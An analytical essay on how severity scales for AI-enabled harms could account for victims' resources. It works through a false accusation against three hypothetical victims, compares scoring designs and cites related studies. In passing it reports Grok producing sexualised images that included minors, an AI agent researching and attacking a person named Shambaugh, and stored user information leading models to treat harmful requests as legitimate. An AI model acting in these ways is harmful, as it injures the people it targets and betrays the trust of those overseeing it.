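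The comparison with software also has an important limit. A victim who understates her resources moves ahead of other victims, whereas an organisation that exaggerates its dependence on a machine changes only the order of its own repairs.

CVSS does offer a solution to a problem with AI incident scales, which may have no way to add up several harms to one person. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formula that version 3 uses to combine three kinds of damage, each rated from 0 to 1:

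combined damage = 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Suppose an assessor rated the bookkeeper's lost sleep, lost job offer and lost flat at 0.5 each. The formula would give 1 − 0.5³ ≈ 0.88, while a scale that used only the worst category would give 0.5. The result cannot exceed 1, however many harms the assessor includes.

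### One accusation and three victims

Suppose someone uses an AI model to write an article that falsely accuses a person of stealing from elderly people, and publishes the same accusation against three people:

- A US senator with a press office and lawyers. Ten million people read the article.
- A shop owner with modest savings and some loyal customers. Five thousand people read it.
- A care worker with no savings and no online presence. Two hundred people read it.

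An assessor gives any such accusation 3 points, plus half a point for every tenfold increase in readers:

base score = 3 + 0.5 × log₁₀(readers)

This score depends on what happened and how far it spread, but not on who the victim is. Counting readers makes sense partly because a false article also harms the people it misleads, such as the senator's voters. The table shows the result for each design. All the scores are illustrative, and the rest of the section explains where they come from.

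| Design | Senator | Shop owner | Care worker | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base score alone | 6.5 | 4.8 | 4.2 | Senator |
| Modifier of 0, 1 or 2 points | 6.5 | 5.8 | 6.2 | Senator, but the care worker passes the shop owner |
| Multiplier of 1, 1.3 or 1.6 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.7 | Care worker |
| Separate recourse rating | 6.5, good | 4.8, partial | 4.2, poor | Depends on who uses the ratings |
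| Default of few resources | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.2 | Shop owner |
| Resources used only for help | 6.5 | 4.8 | 4.2 | Senator for removal, care worker for support |

### Adding points

To use a severity modifier, the assessor needs a rough idea of the victim's resources. In this example, she adds nothing for the senator, 1 point for the shop owner and 2 points for the care worker. The care worker now ranks above the shop owner but still below the senator.

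On this scale, adding 2 points has the same effect as multiplying the number of readers by 10,000, so the care worker's 200 readers count as 2 million. The senator still scores higher because 10 million people read about him. If only 1 million had, his score would have been 6.0 and the care worker would have come first.

The right size for the modifier depends on how much a larger audience adds to a victim's loss. In an earlier example with invented numbers, someone who took 60 days to recover lost 15 times as much as someone who took 4 days. The scale adds half a point for ten times the readers. If that many more readers would double a victim's loss, a 15-fold difference justifies about 2 points. If they would multiply the loss by ten, the same difference justifies only about 0.6 points. An assessor who chose 2 points because it seemed modest could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

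The points added for the number of readers matter as much as the modifier. If every tenfold increase in readers added a full point, the base scores would be 10, 6.7 and 5.3. The same modifiers would then give 10, 7.7 and 7.3, which leaves the order unchanged.

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose a similar modifier, but for vulnerability due to age or mental illness rather than a lack of money or legal help. They point to the sexualised images that Grok made in early 2026. Nearly 10% of the content that investigators recovered showed minors in sexual activities, yet the harm to those children received the same rating on the severity scale as the harm to adults.

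Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, severity alone is enough to escalate an incident at Level 4 or above. The Grok images reached no higher than Level 3 in any category, so raising the level by one for child victims would have been enough to escalate the incident. When a decision depends on a threshold, such a modifier therefore changes the outcome only for cases just below it.

If one vulnerable victim were enough to trigger the modifier, it would apply to almost every large incident. Suppose 5% of people count as vulnerable. An incident with 100 randomly chosen victims then has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994). The modifier would be more useful if it depended on the share of victims who were vulnerable. Gomez and colleagues leave it to future research to reach agreement on how to adjust severity for vulnerability. They also acknowledge that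 a modifier makes one value judgement explicit but does not settle it.

### Multiplying the score

A multiplier needs the same information about the victim, plus a base score on which 6 means twice as much harm as 3. Few severity scales have this property, and the one in this example doesn't.

With multipliers of 1, 1.3 and 1.6, the care worker's score rises from 4.2 to 6.7, which puts her above the senator. If the top multiplier were 1.5, she would score 6.3 and remain below him. The evidence on recovery is not precise enough to justify choosing one of these values over the other.

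Multiplying a score also adds more points to harms that already have high scores. A multiplier of 1.6 adds 1.2 points to a score of 2 but 4.2 points to a score of 7. If the scale stops at 10, harms with base scores of 7 and 8 would both score 10, so the assessor could no longer tell them apart. *CORTEX* (2025), a scoring system for AI risks, avoids this by taking a weighted sum of base severity and five ratings of an AI system's context. The sum always falls between 0 and 1.

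Averaging creates a different problem, because a low second score pulls the first one down. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system for AI agents, uses a score called AIVSS, which averages the CVSS base score with a second score for how much an AI agent amplifies the threat, then multiplies the result by 0.97 because attackers had not yet been seen using these methods. One of the paper's calculations starts from a base score of 8.9 and ends at 6.3. The amplification score lowered the result because it was smaller than the base score. If a platform averaged the senator's 6.5 with a vulnerability score of 0, his score would be 3.25, which would wrongly imply that his press office had undone half of the harm.

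The safest way to use a multiplier is to apply it to an estimated loss before converting that loss into a score. If the care worker loses 1.6 times as much as a typical victim, multiplying the typical loss by 1.6 gives hers. Assessors who don't trust such estimates could rank victims instead, as *AI Harmonics* does with groups. But a ranking of victims by resources can't show whether the care worker's disadvantage is large enough to outweigh the senator's audience, which is 50,000 times larger.

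### Showing recourse separately

The assessor could instead leave the scores at 6.5, 4.8 and 4.2 and add a rating of good, partial or poor for how well each victim can use the available recourse. CVSS treats recovery this way, with a supplemental rating for whether a system recovers automatically, needs its user to step in, or can't be recovered by the user. Each organisation decides how much that rating matters.

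This design needs less private information than a modifier does. An assessor can find out whether a website has an editor, whether anyone has identified the author, and whether the platform answers complaints without asking about the victim's savings. The assessor still needs to know something about the victim to judge whether they can use those routes to redress.

A one-word rating can hide important differences, though. The senator has by far the best chance of publishing a reply, but in an American court he would have to prove actual malice, and the care worker probably wouldn't. Separate ratings for reply, removal and legal action would show these differences, but would make the form longer.

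The main risk is that nobody uses the second rating. A platform could display "poor" beside the care worker's case and still work through its queue in order of severity. Companies' reliance on CVSS base scores suggests that people tend to act on the main score. The separate rating would have more effect if it triggered a rule, for example that a moderator must look at any case with poor recourse within two days.

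### Assuming few resources

The fourth design starts from the worst case, as CVSS does when information is missing. If an organisation hasn't said how much it depends on a system, the formula treats its dependence as high. NVD goes further and gives a flaw the maximum score of 10.0 if the software's maker publishes no details about it.

In the example, all three victims start with the 2 extra points for few resources. The moderator recognises the senator and removes his points. She knows nothing about the shop owner, who keeps both points and comes first with 6.8. The shop owner has more resources than the care worker, but the moderator can't see them, so the shop owner ranks higher because of the larger audience in that case. If she investigated, she would reduce the shop owner's addition to 1 point and get the same scores as with the modifier.

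The moderator will learn nothing about most victims' resources, so most victims will get the same 2 points and their order relative to one another won't change. The default therefore mainly moves recognisable people down the queue. Content rules treat public figures in much the same way, and both approaches fail to distinguish between private individuals.

The incentives are also worse than in software, where a company that conceals the details of a flaw gets a maximum severity score and so has a reason to disclose them. A wealthy victim has a reason to conceal her wealth, because doing so lets her keep the extra points meant for victims with fewer resources.

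A worst-case default makes more sense before a model's release, because testers could all imagine the care worker as the target and nobody would have to reveal anything. But a score based on her would overstate the harm to most people.

### Deciding only who gets help first

The last design leaves victims' resources out of the severity scale and takes them into account when someone has to allocate help. Security engineers have a model for this too, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2019. It produces a decision instead of a number. Hellsten and colleagues describe how users answer a short series of questions, such as whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether it threatens safety or essential services. Software makers, the organisations that run the software, and the bodies that publish warnings answer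 different questions because they make different decisions.

A platform's support team could ask three questions about each victim:

1. Can the victim get the article corrected, or answer it, without our help?
2. Will the victim lose something important soon, such as a job or a home?
3. Would our help make a difference in time?

Suppose the care worker's employer has called her to a meeting on Friday. The answers are no, yes and yes, so someone phones her today. The shop owner can explain the matter to her customers and faces no deadline, so she gets a reply this week. The senator gets a link to the complaint form. Meanwhile, the moderators who remove posts work in order of severity, so they start with the article about the senator, which is misleading the most people.

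These questions are about the victim's situation, not her wealth. They also capture differences in harm that a count of readers misses. If the article's 200 readers include the care worker's employer, she could lose her job, but if they are all strangers in another country, she may lose nothing.

The design works only if removal and support are separate tasks. If the same five people do both, whoever gets help first also gets her article removed first, and the three questions end up modifying severity by an unstated amount. The design also doesn't change what developers test, so a developer who saw only the unchanged scores might still neglect kinds of abuse that mostly affect people with few resources.

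### When the assessor knows the user

Several experiments have tested how assessments change when the assessor knows more about the person at risk. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 48 questions about health and personal finance, based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in those fields invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. They considered income and debt, social support, illness, and access to resources such as technical skills. Highly vulnerable users had problems in several of these areas at once.

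Another language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user whose profile it could see. The results depended on the user:

| User's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, finance | About 5 | About the same |
| Medium, health | About 5 | About 4 |
| High | About 5 | About 3 |

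A rating of 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The same answers became unsafe once the judge had information that the user was, for instance, isolated and in debt. Ratings for users with low vulnerability sometimes rose, which suggests that a modifier should be able to lower a severity score as well as raise it.

In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to the question so that the models could adapt their answers. With more facts, the rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but it stayed about a point below the rating given by a judge without the profile. Choosing the facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than choosing those that users said they would mention. The two lists overlapped heavily, sharing on average 4.5 of the top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

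The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. The results were similar for all three models and in both fields, but Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's ratings against those of human experts. A profile full of misfortunes may also lead a language model to give a low rating because one seems expected. Because the profiles combined many problems, the study can't show how much of the drop came from a lack of savings or support.

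Newer benchmarks also vary the user. *CASTLE* (2026) compares models' safety scores with and without a student's profile. All six models it compared scored higher with the profile, and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved most among the three proprietary ones. *PSG-Agent* (2025) tests AI agents on requests whose safety can change completely depending on the user, in areas such as finance, medicine and careers. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) combines traits such as age and disability with situations such as an emergency, on the grounds that the risk depends on how the two interact. In an early benchmark, *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), the best of 18 models, all now old, scored only 32.2 out of 100 for user-specific safety.

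More information about a user can make a model less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that stored information about the user can lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate. An abuser who had spent months discussing his work as a journalist might find it easier to get a model to write the article about the care worker.

These studies all concern people who use a model, not the third parties users harm. They support the general claim that the same output can be safe for one person and unsafe for another. They don't show how much a false accusation hurts someone without savings, or whether assessors could judge that correctly.

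### What an assessor can find out

When someone asks a model to write an accusation against the care worker, the prompt may include only her name and job. The model could search the web to find out whether she has an audience, a lawyer or a secure income, but then it would be investigating a stranger to protect her. The agent that attacked Shambaugh began with similar research. A model can avoid such research by refusing to invent crimes about any named private individual, whatever their resources.

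A platform could ask the victim directly, but it would then have to store the answers. A list of people with no savings, no lawyer and no one to help them would be valuable to a fraudster, so a leak could cause the harm the platform was trying to prevent. Answers to the support team's questions about deadlines and alternatives reveal much less, and the platform can delete them when it closes the case.

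Using a group as a proxy avoids personal questions but misclassifies many people. Suppose 200 of 1,000 victims have few resources, and the platform guesses which ones from their neighbourhoods. If it classifies 80% of each category correctly, it will flag 160 of the 200 and also 160 of the other 800. Half of the people it flags will get extra points they don't need, and 40 people who need the points will get none. Developers' existing predictions of users' ages may be accurate enough to turn on a content filter but not to decide who waits longer for help.

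### Disagreement and false claims

Assessors would also disagree about how to rate the same facts. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 professional users of CVSS to rate common software flaws and found that they interpreted several parts of the scale differently. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% changed at least one severity rating. Each person rated four flaws, so a 25% chance of changing each rating, independently of the others, would be enough to produce that figure (1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68).

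Clearer definitions might help, because the wording of the scale explained more of the inconsistency than the raters' experience did. But a definition of "few resources" wouldn't help assessors who didn't read it, and 30% of the participants had never read the CVSS documentation. Resources are probably also harder to define than most features of software. Some disagreement would remain anyway because people differ about what is harmful. *Just a strange pic* (2025) describes research showing that raters' experiences, cultures and moral intuitions affect their judgements.

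Small differences between scores are therefore unreliable. With the modifier, the senator is only 0.3 points ahead of the care worker. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the assessor would put them in the intended order only about 58% of the time. Without the modifier, the gap is 2.3 points and the figure would be about 95%. The modifier can thus make a clear ranking close to random, although the unmodified order may still be wrong.

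Whole scoring systems can also produce conflicting results. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared four of them on 600 software flaws. According to Hellsten and colleagues, only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four, though that is more overlap than chance alone would produce (fewer than one flaw). The results differ partly because the systems measure different things, such as the damage a flaw could do and the chance that someone will exploit it. An assessor who combined loss, reporting rates and moral weight in a single number would hide the same kind of difference.

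Some people would also lie about how severe their harassment was. In its *Hate Severity Report Option*, ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hate, recommends that platforms let users rate the severity of their harassment. ADL thinks this would help platforms find urgent cases, but warns that hateful groups could flood the high-priority queue. It gives no figures for how often this happens.

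When few cases are urgent, even a small rate of exaggeration can fill the urgent queue mostly with false claims. Suppose a platform gets 1,000 genuine complaints, 50 of them from people who urgently need help. If 10% of the other 950 also claim to be urgent, the urgent queue has 145 cases, and about a third are truly urgent. If a hostile group adds 500 false claims, the queue grows to 645 cases, and fewer than 8% are truly urgent. A team that can check 100 cases a day in random order would then reach only about eight of the 50 people on the first day.

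ADL suggests wording the options so that attackers can't easily tell which has the highest priority. But honest victims couldn't tell either, and a victim with a friend at the platform might learn which one to choose. Asking for proof, such as a letter from a landlord, would stop many false claims but also exclude people who can't produce it in time. It may work better to grant the first request for urgent help on trust, check a random sample afterwards, and limit new accounts. ADL also recommends letting bystanders report, which would help someone like the care worker, who may not know the article exists.

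### Better recourse for everyone

A platform could avoid most of these problems by improving recourse for all victims instead of deciding who needs it most. Suppose 100 people complain to it about false articles each day. Twenty of them have no other way to limit the damage and lose 10 points of well-being for each day the article stays up. The other 80 lose 2 points a day. The table compares three policies.

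| Policy | Wait for the 20 | Wait for the 80 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits the same time | 5 days | 5 days | 1,800 points |
| Perfect sorting, same staff | 1 day | 6 days | 1,160 points |
| Faster service for everyone | 2 days | 2 days | 720 points |

Perfect sorting helps a great deal, as much as cutting everyone's wait from 5 days to about 3.2. But if half of the 20 fast places went to the wrong people, sorting would reduce the total loss only to 1,560 points. The platform could achieve the same result by cutting everyone's wait to 4.3 days, without asking anyone about their circumstances.

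The choice between sorting victims by need and speeding up help for everyone depends on what causes the delay. The 2024 audit of X showed that the platform could act quickly on copyright claims, so fixing its form for reporting non-consensual nudity would have been better than sorting victims by need. A charity with two caseworkers has a stronger reason to sort, because it can't halve everyone's wait through effort alone.

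Faster removal also shows that severity scales can understate improvements. If an article gets half of its readers on the first day, removing it after one day spares the senator 5 million readers, the shop owner 2,500 and the care worker 100. Yet each score falls by only about 0.15 points on the illustrative scale, so a platform that judged its progress by average severity might hardly notice the improvement.

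Better recourse for everyone won't help everyone equally. A form is useless to the care worker until someone tells her about the article, and quick removal won't get back a job she has already lost. Faster removal also makes it easier for people to get truthful articles taken down, unless the writers have an equally quick way to appeal. A platform with a two-day wait still has to decide whose complaint to read first, so it could keep the support team's three questions for the few people who can't wait that long.
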